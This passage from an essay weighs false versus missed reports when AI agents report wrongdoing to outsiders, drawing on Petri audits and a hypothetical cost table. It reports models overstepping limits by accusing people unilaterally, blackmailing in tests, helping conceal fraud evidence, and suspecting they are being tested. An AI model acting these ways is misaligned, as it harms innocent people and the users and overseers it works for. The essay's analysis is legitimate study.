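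Petri's judge also raised false alarms. It sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned behaviour even when its written criteria explicitly excluded the case, apparently because something else in the transcript seemed worth pointing out. Adding categories such as "warrants attention" sometimes helped, because the judge could use those instead. Anthropic describes this as an informal observation. As a similar, simple precaution, a committed agent's detector could have a category for events that are odd but not provocations.

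The audits are limited evidence of how models would behave in real offices. Many transcripts contain signs that the scenario is artificial, such as messages dated earlier than the model's training data. When the scenario was set inside an AI company, some models said they thought they were being tested. The experiments on reporting also predate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A later post by Anthropic describes substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in the company's earlier blackmail tests, but a model could stop blackmailing people and still report innocent ones.

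### What fewer false reports would cost

Anthropic considers reporting to outsiders generally inappropriate for current AI systems. It cites privacy, leaks from confused attempts to report, and the fact that these systems often see only part of a situation and misunderstand what they do see. Training models never to report anything would be the simplest remedy. It would reduce F to zero, but it would also reduce T to zero.

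A model with no inclination to act on wrongdoing may also go beyond staying silent and help conceal it. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau and Fung (2026) put 16 recent models in a scenario where a company's profits depended on hiding fraud and harm. Most of the models explicitly chose to suppress the evidence, although some resisted strongly. The study used one scenario designed to bring out this behaviour, so it doesn't show how often models miss or conceal real wrongdoing in general.

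Developers can address part of this problem without accepting more false reports. A model can refuse to delete a file and tell its user why, without accusing anyone to an outsider. The choice is harder when telling the user achieves nothing because the user is involved.

*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues for training models to report in such cases. AI systems inside a company can read files and staff messages that few outsiders see. The essay accepts that the present unplanned attempts are undesirable, and that it is unclear whether current systems could do better. But it argues that nobody has yet tried to train systems to do this well, for instance by matching a report to the strength of the evidence. It also predicts that models could learn to investigate further before they report. This is compatible with Anthropic's position, which concerns current systems. Both leave open how far training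 can lower F without lowering T too much.

A hypothetical example illustrates what is at stake. Suppose an agent reviews 10,000 business matters, of which ten involve serious wrongdoing.

| Policy | T | F | Real cases reported | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on moderate suspicion | 0.80 | 0.02 | 8 | about 200 |
| Report only when nearly certain | 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 | about 10 |
| Pass moderate suspicions to an investigator | 0.72 | 0.0004 | about 7 | about 4 |

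Requiring near certainty avoids about 190 false reports but misses three more real cases. That is better overall unless missing a real case is more than about 63 times as bad as making a false report. Missing a case of padded expense claims probably isn't that bad, but missing a company that hides deaths caused by its medicine could easily be.

The third policy assumes an investigator who confirms 90% of real cases and 2% of false ones. It results in more wrongdoing being found and fewer false reports than the strict policy. Like Petrov, the investigator can draw on his own evidence. In the clean-water case, he could have the water tested.

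Within a company, the scheme works only if the investigator is independent of the people under suspicion. The models in the Petri experiments sensibly went outside the company only when managers appeared to be involved. But an agent learns about the managers from the same documents that made it suspicious. If it mistakes ordinary secrecy for guilt, it may also take a manager's request for discretion as a sign of complicity, and bypass the person who could have explained the matter.

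An outside regulator could also investigate before punishing anyone. The company might still suffer from leaked documents or the cost of an inquiry, but the agent's first judgement would not decide the outcome. The FBI could have looked into the $24 that Sonnet said was stolen and closed the case. Shambaugh had no such protection, because the agent published its accusation immediately after writing it.
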